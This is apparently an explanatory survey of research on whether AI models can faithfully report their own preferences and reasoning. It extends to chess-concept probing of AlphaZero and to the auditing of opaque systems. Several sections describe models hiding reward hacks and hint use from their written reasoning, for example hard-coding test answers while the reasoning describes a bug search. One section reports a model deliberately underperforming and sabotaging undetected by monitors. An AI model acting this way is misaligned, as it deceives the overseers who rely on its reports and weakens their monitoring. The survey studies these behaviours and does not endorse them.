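Another experiment tested this idea on the 14-billion-parameter version, which has 40 layers and could not report its preferences after ordinary training. When the adapter could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more faithful. This restriction also leaves fewer weights to train, so Atkinson and colleagues also tried allowing changes only in late layers. Faithfulness was then zero or negative. The location of the changes therefore mattered, not just their number, although nobody has explained why the preferences move to earlier layers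 as training continues.

### Whether the report and the choice have the same cause

A faithful report could still be an accident. A model might learn to choose quiet machines in one part of the network and learn to say "quiet" in another, with no connection between them. A report is *grounded* if the same internal states that drive the behaviour also cause the report. (This differs from the grounding of words in the world, which concerns what a state is about.)

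To look for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on the choices of a single new character. They placed one of each pair on top of the early version of the model and the other on top of the late version. Both made good choices, but only those on the late version reported them accurately. For every component $j$ of an adapter, the researchers estimated its contribution $a_j$ to the choices and its contribution $b_j$ to the reports. They then calculated how similar the two patterns were:

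$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_j a_j b_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j b_j^2}}.$$

The average was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices relied most on layer 38 in the faithful models and layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

These contributions are estimates, so the researchers also intervened directly. They switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and measured how much of its effect on the other task came back. Faithful adapters needed between an eighth and a twelfth as many parts to recover the same amount. This is good evidence that choosing and reporting used some of the same parts.

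The test can't yet certify an individual report, because the two groups' scores overlap. Every faithful adapter also used the late version of the model, so the score might partly reflect how long that version had been trained. Comparing characters within the early version avoids this problem, but the correlation between similarity and faithfulness there was only 0.20. Atkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which describes its preferences accurately through a mechanism unrelated to them.

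### Earlier evidence of accurate reports

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that a model could report a broad tendency it had learned only from examples. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of data) to make risky or cautious choices. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues note in *Self-Interpretability* (2025) that the models could say which tendency they had without any cue in the prompt. But they point out that learning to take risks might also have taught the models to describe themselves as risk-takers without inspecting their own states.

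The same doubt applies to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). The models in this study became broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning and described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful once further training corrected their behaviour. In some smaller models, however, the self-descriptions improved more than the behaviour did.

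Plunkett and colleagues wanted reports too detailed to come from a general self-image. They devised the shopping task that Atkinson and colleagues later adopted, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters. The correlation between reported and actual preferences was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the models' answers to the same questions had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01 with the preferences they later learned, so common sense explains almost none of the accuracy.

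The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest value of about 0.80 that psychologists have found in people. The correlation also rose for characters for whom the researchers had instilled no preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 in the larger model. This rise is harder to interpret, because the models may have relied on common sense for both the choices and the reports, and the training may have taught them to use the scale from −100 to 100 more consistently.

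*Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers. The models did this better than other models trained on the same data about them. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. Plunkett and colleagues note that a model could make these predictions by silently working out its answer and then describing it, without knowing why it would answer that way.

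### Descriptions that fit any AI system

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked ordinary models about ordinary behaviour and got a far less favourable result. They measured how often each model did things such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, or lying under pressure. They used nine sets of tests and twelve model configurations, three of which were recent leading models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. For each set, they compared the rates each model predicted for different circumstances with the rates they measured.

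| What the model received | Question about itself | Question about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

The entries are average correlations between prediction and behaviour. Given only a description, models could barely predict when they were more likely to misbehave. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every exam subject. Seeing the test questions helped, but asking the model about itself brought no advantage, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is within the range of chance. Other models' average predictions about *themselves* correlated even more strongly with the target model's behaviour, at +0.35.

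One might suspect that all these models behave alike, so that there was nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the share of behaviour specific to each model as

$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2.$$

Here $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 4% for a test of which exam subjects are hard, but about 97% for some tests of whether a model follows company policy while using tools. So in some cases there was plenty to know. But those tests involve long interactions, and a model that sees only the opening situation may do badly because the rest is hard to foresee.

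The one clear effect of asking about the model itself was that, on the tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The leading models' reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', although the data don't rule out a small improvement.

### Why both sets of results can be true

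Part of the explanation is how accurate a generic guess would be in each experiment. Samsa's tastes were random, so a model that relied on common sense would score close to zero. Released models learned from similar text and received similar training, so a good general description of AI assistants fits most of them fairly well. A model's report about itself has to be unusually specific to be more accurate than that description.

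The reports also concern different kinds of fact. A weight on noise affects every choice of washing machine, so the network has to represent something like it each time. But the model can answer any one chemistry question without representing that it gives way to objections on 30% of them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that such a rate exists only in the policy as a whole, and that a model can't work it out from the calculation behind any one answer. To learn the rate, the model would need a record of its behaviour, as people do to learn how often they interrupt others.

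Even when Blandfort and Pawar gave a model its own results from other circumstances, it predicted its own behaviour less well (+0.19) than a separate model that read the same results predicted the first model's behaviour (+0.28). Fine-tuning models on these records taught them to predict some of their behaviour, but it also changed that behaviour, so their new reports partly described how they had behaved before the fine-tuning.

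The amount of training also affects what a model can report. If Atkinson and colleagues had stopped at checkpoint 1000, they would have concluded that a model can choose well while hardly able to report its preferences. Released models acquired their many dispositions with very different amounts of training. Some of these dispositions may be reportable, as Samsa's tastes eventually were, and an average over nine sets of tests could easily hide them.

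None of the studies that found accurate reports shows what happens after reward training. Betley, Plunkett, Atkinson and their colleagues all trained their models on examples of the right answer, and so did *Looking Inward*. Blandfort and Pawar tested models as their developers had released them, so the behaviour came from a mix of text prediction and several kinds of later training. Reward training could, in principle, store a preference in the same layers as training on examples, but these experiments do not show whether it does.

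### Shortcuts that models use and don't mention

The best evidence about reward training comes from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues studied it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They slipped hints into questions, for instance a remark that pointed to a particular answer. If a model switches to the suggested answer when the hint is there, the hint evidently influenced it, and one can check whether the written reasoning says so:

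$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{answers that used the hint and mentioned it}}{\text{answers that used the hint}}.$$

The rate was often below 20%. According to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), rewarding correct final answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training let models earn reward without doing the task properly (a reward hack), they exploited the hack and left it out of their reasoning, even though nobody had penalised them for mentioning it.

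Later work describes similar behaviour. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward training can make models rely more on hints without a proportional rise in how often they admit it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a programming task to study an especially misleading version. The model has to repair faulty code and is rewarded for passing tests that it can see. It can succeed by writing a table of the expected answers into the program while its reasoning describes a search for the bug.

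Rewards for final answers leave the reasoning unscored, and having a second model score it doesn't necessarily help. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that such a model, like a human rater, sees only the text. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used GPT-4o as a stand-in because the scorers that the developers actually used were not available. GPT-4o preferred the response that hid the influence of a hint in 63% to 71% of comparisons, depending on which model had written the responses.

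The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models trained to reason produce more faithful written reasoning than ordinary models, though it is not always faithful. It also finds that models often reveal a hack that takes several steps to work out, but tend not to mention one they can carry out directly. This makes sense if a model needs to write down its intermediate results. A hint such as "the answer is C" requires none, so the model can use it without writing anything down.

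Developers rely on models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and this reasoning may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable widely released model, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed.

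OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reward training, because the two models differ in other ways. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run the same layers repeatedly and so do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

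### Comparing a report with the calculation behind it

For a simple task, researchers can sometimes trace how a model reached its answer and compare that with the model's own explanation. Lindsey and colleagues did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) for a Claude model adding 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum's approximate size while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Its training text included many explanations of that method, but nothing in its training described the one it actually used.

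A wrong explanation of addition doesn't rule out access to other internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for it by inserting a concept into a model's activations. He recorded the activations $h$ just before the model answered a request to say something about a word $w$, and subtracted the average for other words:

$$v_w = h(w) - \overline{h(w')}.$$

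The difference $v_w$ represents a concept, such as "bread". Lindsey added a multiple of it to the model's activations at a chosen layer, told the model that someone might be inserting a thought, and asked whether it noticed one.

1. *Accuracy.* The model must be right about whether there is an inserted concept, and which one.
2. *Grounding.* The answer must depend on the internal state. The insertion tests this, because the experimenter changes the state and sees whether the answer changes.
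3. *Internality.* The model must not find out by reading its own output. Lindsey therefore counted only answers that reported the insertion before they mentioned the concept.
4. *A representation of the state itself.* A pattern for "love" might simply push the model to complete "I am thinking about" with "love". Saying that a thought is out of place requires a further step.

Lindsey did not directly demonstrate the fourth condition, but his question makes the simplest explanation less likely. Inserting concepts did not make the model answer yes more often to unrelated questions.

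When Lindsey inserted a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected it about 20% of the time, and it never reported one in 100 trials without an inserted concept. A concept could influence the model's words even when the model did not report it. After Lindsey inserted "ocean", for example, the model said it noticed nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

In another experiment, he wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. But when he also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as a report of an intention should. But tampering with that state could also make the model claim an intention it had never formed.

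*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked for the stage of training that gives models the ability to detect an inserted concept. With only its initial training, Gemma3-27B reported an inserted concept about 42% of the time when there was none, roughly as often as when there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, fine-tuning on example answers did not produce the ability. It appeared after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. It did not appear when the researchers trained the model on the preferred answers alone, or when they used DPO but shuffled which answer in each pair was the preferred one.

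DPO learns from comparisons between answers, as reward training from human ratings does, but it needs no separate scoring model and doesn't have the model try out new answers. The result is therefore indirect evidence that learning from better and worse answers can create an ability to report. However, it concerns a concept that researchers briefly inserted, while a learned disposition is stored in the weights and may not leave such a distinct trace.

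Later training can also suppress reports. Many models learn to refuse certain requests and to deny having thoughts. Removing the internal pattern responsible for refusals from Gemma3-27B raised the share of inserted concepts it detected from 10.8% to 63.8%, and raised false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

### How much of a network's activity can reach words

Gurnee and colleagues tried to identify the internal states that a model is in a position to talk about. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they asked how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, from which the network reads off its next word. They averaged this effect over many positions in a thousand texts:

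$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

Applying $J_\ell$ to the activations at some moment produces a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. The averaging picks out states that could lead the model to say words in many contexts, not just the current one.

At any moment, only a few words ranked highly, and most of the network's activity lay outside the patterns that correspond to them. With these patterns suppressed, a model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Similarly, a person can describe a plan but not how her eyes recognised a face.

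The method also found words inside the models that the models did not write. In one model that had learned to appeal to the biases of the scorers used in its training, these words included "reward" and "bias". So a model can represent a learned aim in a form it could put into words, and still not mention it.

The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the patterns that the training had implanted largely undid the improvement. The states used for reports can therefore also guide behaviour, as grounding requires. But as in Blandfort and Pawar's attempt to teach models about themselves, a complication is that training a model to give a certain report also changed what it did.

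Grammar is a more everyday example of the difference between using knowledge and stating it. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Zhanyu Chen and Jumelet (2026) used pairs of sentences that differ only in one ending, one of them ungrammatical. They checked whether a model gave the correct sentence a higher probability, and separately asked it which sentence was correct. The released models got 78.3% right by probability and 69.6% when asked, averaged over 101 languages and the largest model from each of six families. The models had evidently learned some grammar that they couldn't use to answer questions about it. Gemma 4, however, did better when asked. The two scores hardly differed in languages with little training text, because the models knew so little grammar that there wasn't much they could fail to state.

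### Which kind of failure each finding represents

The table sorts these findings by the four ways a system can fail to explain itself and gives the source of the behaviour in each case.

| Kind of failure | Finding | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None: the report is fairly accurate | Risk-taking in Betley and colleagues; random tastes in Plunkett and colleagues and, late in training, in Atkinson and colleagues | Training on examples |
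| No means of reporting | Activity outside the patterns that Gurnee and colleagues could connect with words | Models as released |
| Wrong report | Schoolbook addition; predictions in Blandfort and Pawar that fit AI agents in general | Models as released |
| Unused ability, or a wrong report if the reasoning gives another cause | Hints and reward hacks in Yanda Chen and colleagues | Reward training, together with earlier training |
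| Unused ability | Inserted concepts that a model notices once researchers remove its refusals, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Researchers inserted the concepts |
| Possibly missing concepts | Random patterns in Lindsey | Researchers inserted the patterns |

Some cases are hard to classify as either a lack of means or an unused ability. At checkpoint 1000, the shopping model had preferences and could produce numbers, but it seems to have stored the preferences where they could not inform the numbers. If so, it lacked the means to report these preferences, even though it could talk about almost anything else. But its reports were much more faithful when Atkinson and colleagues let it reason in writing before answering, which suggests an unused ability. However, reasoning may have made the model rely on common sense for both its choices and its reports, in which case the two would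 match without revealing anything about the preferences it had learned.

Missing concepts are the hardest to demonstrate, because the method of Gurnee and colleagues finds only states that correspond to a single word or word fragment. The closest evidence comes from Lindsey, who inserted random patterns with no known meaning into Opus 4.1. At high strength, the model detected something in 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave for the patterns, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible regularity. The model may have correctly detected a pattern but misidentified it. Nobody can say which word would have been correct, because nobody knows whether the patterns mean anything.

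## Drawing out knowledge that the system cannot state

A skill can seem impossible to describe until an outsider finds the right words, as happened with the chick sexers. A trained network is easier to study than a person in one way, because researchers can record and change every number inside it. AlphaZero, which learned chess from self-play and can't give reasons for its moves, is a good test case.

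### Reading human concepts from a chess network

Chess players judge a position using concepts such as king safety or the "bishop pair" (still having both bishops). Nobody gave AlphaZero these concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether its network had learned to represent them. They used linear probes, the same kind of simple classifier used to find plans in the Sokoban agent.

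For each position $i$ in a large set from human games, a short program calculates the value $c_i$ of a concept. For the bishop pair this is 1 or 0, and for king safety it is a score. The researchers also record the network's activations $z_i$ at one layer. They then look for the probe weights $w$ and constant $b$ that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w^{\top}z_i + b - c_i\right)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

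The first term measures how far the probe's predictions are from the true values. The second discourages the probe from using more activations than necessary, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe also limits its output to the range from 0 to 1. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the probe's score comes from 30,000 positions it did not train on.

A good probe score can be misleading. The board shows whether a player has both bishops, so any network that passes the board along contains this information in some form. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of probe on the raw board and on the network before training, when its weights were random. If a probe does better on the trained network than on either of these, training has put the concept into a form that a very simple calculation can extract.

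The researchers tried the components of Stockfish's evaluation function and 116 concepts that they had programmed themselves, and many passed this test. For many concepts, the probes did badly until about step 32,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, then improved quickly. Within the network, the probes' scores usually rose over roughly the first ten of its twenty blocks of layers and then levelled off.

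A few concepts became harder to read from AlphaZero's network as it grew stronger. The network matched Stockfish's measure of threats more closely at first, then less closely. Another probe predicted Stockfish's total score. In all twelve of its most extreme overestimates of White's position relative to Stockfish's score, White could capture the black queen. Stockfish's formula probably scored the board as it stood, while the network had already accounted for the capture.

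McGrath and colleagues note that such probes show correlation, not causation. Someone must also program each concept before probing for it, so probes can detect a network's concepts only if people can already state them.

### Finding concepts that human games lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts without naming them in advance. They treated a concept as a direction $v$ in the space of the network's activations, so $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations $z$.

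1. *Choosing positions.* They took two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, 75 rating points apart, and kept only positions where the two preferred different moves. The right move there probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late.
2. *Comparing continuations.* Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at step $t$ of the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers, and $z_t^-$ those at the same step of a worse one. The researchers looked for a direction with few non-zero entries that satisfies

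$$v\cdot z_t^+ \;\geq\; v\cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The preferred continuation then contains at least as much of the concept at every step. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed.
3. *Testing whether the concept can be taught.* As the student, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.
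4. *Testing whether the concept is new.* The researchers recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They then tried to reconstruct $v$ from the main directions in each set, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. To check the method, Schut and colleagues applied it to strategic themes that people had already labelled. Pushing the network's activations in the direction for a theme made the network better at puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that these directions can influence its moves as well as correlate with them.

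The test for novelty is less convincing than the test for teachability. It compares AlphaZero's games with human games, and a strong player might understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The students in the final experiment were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all among the best players in the world. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give the results anonymously as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

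| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but there would be a one in sixteen chance of this even if each had been equally likely to improve or get worse. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before.

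The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem than the small number of players. The later puzzles may have been easier, and Schut and colleagues accept that difficulty varied. The players may also have learned only that AlphaZero tends to avoid the natural-looking move. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have shown how much of the improvement came from the concepts themselves. The experiment suggests that people can learn some of these concepts, but it doesn't show how many or how well.

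The players' comments include details that the scores leave out. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. This left Black's pawn on h6, where it weakened the king's defences. In one continuation, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, but without the pawn on h6 the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster explained that the pawn also gave White a target for an advance on that side. This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

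Another grandmaster had the opposite experience with a concept about valuing space over material. The player found the move AlphaZero chose in a puzzle before the lesson, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards.

None of the players received a definition of the concepts. The published version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), explains that it is difficult to label the concepts without oversimplifying them. Its description of one, "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", would give a player little help in choosing a move. The players learned from examples, as apprentice chick sexers do, and they might find the concepts just as hard to define. But unlike AlphaZero, they could give reasons for particular moves.

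### How much of a preference fits into stated criteria

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a written description leaves out of people's judgements of texts. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields. These judgements included whether a conference accepted a paper and how many votes a story received. For each kind of judgement, they compared three predictors.

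- The *verifiable* model uses only programs that check features of a text, such as whether a software patch makes a failing test pass.
- The *articulated* model adds criteria stated in words, such as whether every step of a proof follows from the last. A language model decides how well each text meets them.
- The *full* model is a language model trained directly on the texts and the judgements, and it also receives the scores on the criteria.

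Their measure of success, called AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that stated criteria capture is

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{articulated}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}.$$

For votes on stories in an online writing forum, the articulated model scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792, a share of 57%. The researchers put the share at 85% or more in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and at 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review, although individual tasks within a field vary. Stated criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference in votes on jokes, even though the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. The gap between the two models also tended to be wider when more people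 took part in a judgement, which fits Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge.

The researchers might have missed the right criteria. For the story votes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the articulated model's score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate that further searching would raise it to only 0.668. The full model could also be relying on factors unrelated to quality, such as the time of day when someone posted a story. Correcting for more and more of these factors lowered the full model's score towards 0.73. If we use these two limits, stated criteria capture about 73% of the preference for stories rather than 57%, so a gap remains, but its size depends heavily on the corrections.

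Spangher and colleagues define this gap by what one method fails to capture, and they support it by ruling out other explanations one at a time. They don't call it a measurement of tacit knowledge. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, and a language model did all the scoring, so better criteria or a better judge might narrow the gap. Votes and citations reflect attention as well as quality. Even if the full model has learned something the criteria miss, that may not be what guides a human reader.

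Two people examined texts that the full model rated highly and the articulated model did not. They could often say what these texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist or an original idea, but these ordinary terms are hard to apply. The full model had trained on thousands of other texts from the same source, which could help it recognise an unusual story. A judge who sees one story at a time may understand the word "original" but lack other stories to compare it with. Some of the full model's knowledge may therefore seem impossible to state only because the model has seen more texts than the judge.

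When the full and articulated models disagreed about which paper was cited more, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. This gap matters for reward training because developers can use either kind of model to supply the reward. A developer who rewards only the written criteria leaves out whatever made the full model more accurate.

### Putting experts' habits into words

If experts can't describe their own skill, a language model might describe it from examples of their work. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tried this with mathematics tutors. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 conversations that end with a child's mistake, each with a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert, and prompted it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced a list of steps. They compared this list with a three-step guide that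 other researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics and used answers from 456 of them. Each saw one kind of guidance, or none, and wrote replies to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how much higher the experts' replies to the same mistakes scored on average.

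| Guidance given to novices | Experts' lead, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's list, written without any conversations | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's list from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's list from the conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

With the last list, novices scored about as well as the experts and half a point higher than with the interview guide. The gain came mainly from higher scores for caring, since the difference in usefulness was too small to be reliable. The list's instructions were to begin by acknowledging the student's effort and end with encouragement.

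The experts could probably have said this already, since the interview guide included encouraging the student, though only as one of many options. Cho and colleagues suggest that their list worked better because it gave this advice as a concrete instruction and placed it near the top. If so, part of the experts' difficulty was knowing what a beginner needs to hear.

Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write replies using different kinds of guidance. General tips from a college's tutoring page did about as well overall as the list drawn from the experts, although the experts' list made the replies more useful. Replies written with that list also scored higher than the experts' own. We therefore can't judge from the scores how closely the list matches the experts' thinking, since a perfect description of it should produce replies about as good as theirs. Experienced human tutors broadly agreed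 with GPT-4o's ratings on a sample of 40 replies, so the improvement was probably real, but guidance can help novices without describing how experts think.

### Explanations made up afterwards

The psychologist Fiery Cushman defends explanations of this kind in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). When people rationalise, they act first, then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and often adopt them. Cushman argues that this can be a way of learning, even though it looks like self-deception.

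1. Habits, instincts and social norms influence what people do without any weighing of consequences.
2. Past rewards, natural selection and culture shaped these influences, so the resulting behaviour often suits people's circumstances.
3. Behaviour that suits the circumstances carries information about them.
4. By asking what would have made an action reasonable, people can turn this information into beliefs and desires that they can use in new situations.

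Cushman calls the result a useful fiction because it can improve the person's later reasoning, even though she did not act for those reasons.

The traditional maize recipe shows how this could work. A cook who wonders why everyone boils maize with lime might conclude that maize is less nourishing without it. She would be right about maize, even though cooks actually used lime to make a better dough. If her family moved somewhere without lime, they would know from her invented reason about a danger that isn't stated in the recipe.

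She might equally have concluded that lime drives out evil spirits. Both stories fit the recipe, and Bayes' rule shows why the recipe can't decide between them. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are two stories about a behaviour $B$, then

$$\frac{P(S_1 \mid B)}{P(S_2 \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid S_1)}{P(B \mid S_2)} \times \frac{P(S_1)}{P(S_2)}.$$

When both stories predict the behaviour equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, so observing the behaviour does not change their relative probability, and neither does telling one of them more fluently.

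Sometimes there is nothing useful to extract. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why they had chosen it, none mentioned its position. Because the pairs were identical, any explanation based on quality was wrong about the choice and gave the shoppers no information about stockings. Cushman's argument applies only where some process has fitted the behaviour to the facts.

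Reward training doesn't always give a system knowledge of the subject it responds to. If raters have rewarded a chatbot for flattery, it may praise every poem. Someone who asks what would make this praise reasonable may conclude that the poems are good, when the praise actually reflects what the raters liked.

An explanation from outside therefore has to be tested both as the reason the plan is right and as the reason AlphaZero chose it. The claim about the pawn on h6 passes the first test, because the sacrifice fails without the pawn. For the second, researchers would have to change how the network represents the pawn and see whether AlphaZero still plays the bishop to g5.

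### What outsiders can and cannot supply

Outsiders can help most when a system has no means of reporting. AlphaZero doesn't produce language, but a probe can detect the bishop pair in its activations, and people already have a word for it. A language model's wrong report is harder to correct. To give a better explanation, an outsider has to test what drives the behaviour; otherwise she may replace one plausible explanation with another. If a model could report something but doesn't, asking it a better question will often be easier than searching its activations.

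When people lack the concept, researchers can still find a direction in the network that corresponds to it and positions that illustrate it. A strong player may learn to use the concept from those positions, but it may be years before anyone can put it into words, if anyone ever does.

Knowledge that no one has managed to state may still be possible to state. For decades no one could explain how experts sexed chicks, but eventually someone did. A network's weights are trivially a complete statement of what it knows, but no one could learn chess from a printout of them, so the claim that some knowledge can't be stated has to be about descriptions short enough for people to understand and use.

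An extension of the grandmaster experiment could test that claim. One group of players would study example positions for a concept, a second would study the best available written descriptions of it, including some by players who had already learned it, and a third would study unrelated positions. If the first group kept doing better than the second on new puzzles, even after writers improved and lengthened the descriptions, that would be good evidence that part of the concept can't yet be stated, though someone with a better vocabulary might state it later.

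## What an audit can establish when the system cannot explain itself

In an audit, outsiders check what a system does, why it does it, or both. Suppose a bank uses a trained program to score loan applicants. An auditor can count how many approved applicants repaid and investigate whether the scores depend on postcodes. Good repayment figures wouldn't show whether the scores depend on postcodes, because the program might predict well by using them.

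Auditors can draw on the system's track record, its own account of itself, and an inspection of its internals.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | How often the system succeeds in cases like those tested | Why it succeeds, and what it will do in other cases |
| The system's own account | What to test next, including things the auditor hadn't thought of | Whether the account is true, until someone checks it against behaviour |
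| Inspection of internals | Which states drive a behaviour, if changing them changes the behaviour | Whether other states drive it too, and what to call a state that matches no human concept |

### Whether serious decisions require reasons

Many people think a good track record isn't enough when the stakes are high. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. In a serious decision, such as a diagnosis or a prison sentence, people should rely on an output only if they have good grounds to trust it.
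2. Only reasons that support that particular output provide good grounds.
3. Some trained systems can't give such reasons, and nobody else can supply them.
4. So people should not rely on those systems for serious decisions.

Alex John London rejects the second premise in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilizes mood. Trials gave doctors good grounds for using both. London adds that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a persuasive explanation can be a worse guide than a trial. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors in the 1980s gave patients drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo,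 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of AI apply a double standard. A judge can't describe what her neurons did, and people's stated reasons are sometimes rationalisations, but we still accept an explanation in terms of what she believed and wanted to achieve. Zerilli and colleagues think we should ask machines for this kind of explanation rather than a full account of their workings.

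Gillies replies to a similar argument by the philosopher Cameron Buckner in *Deep Learning and Knowledge*. Gillies agrees that human skills are often opaque but denies that all human decisions are, since a judge has to give reasons for her verdict. Those reasons are useful even if something else led her to the verdict, because an appeal court can check whether the law and the evidence support it.

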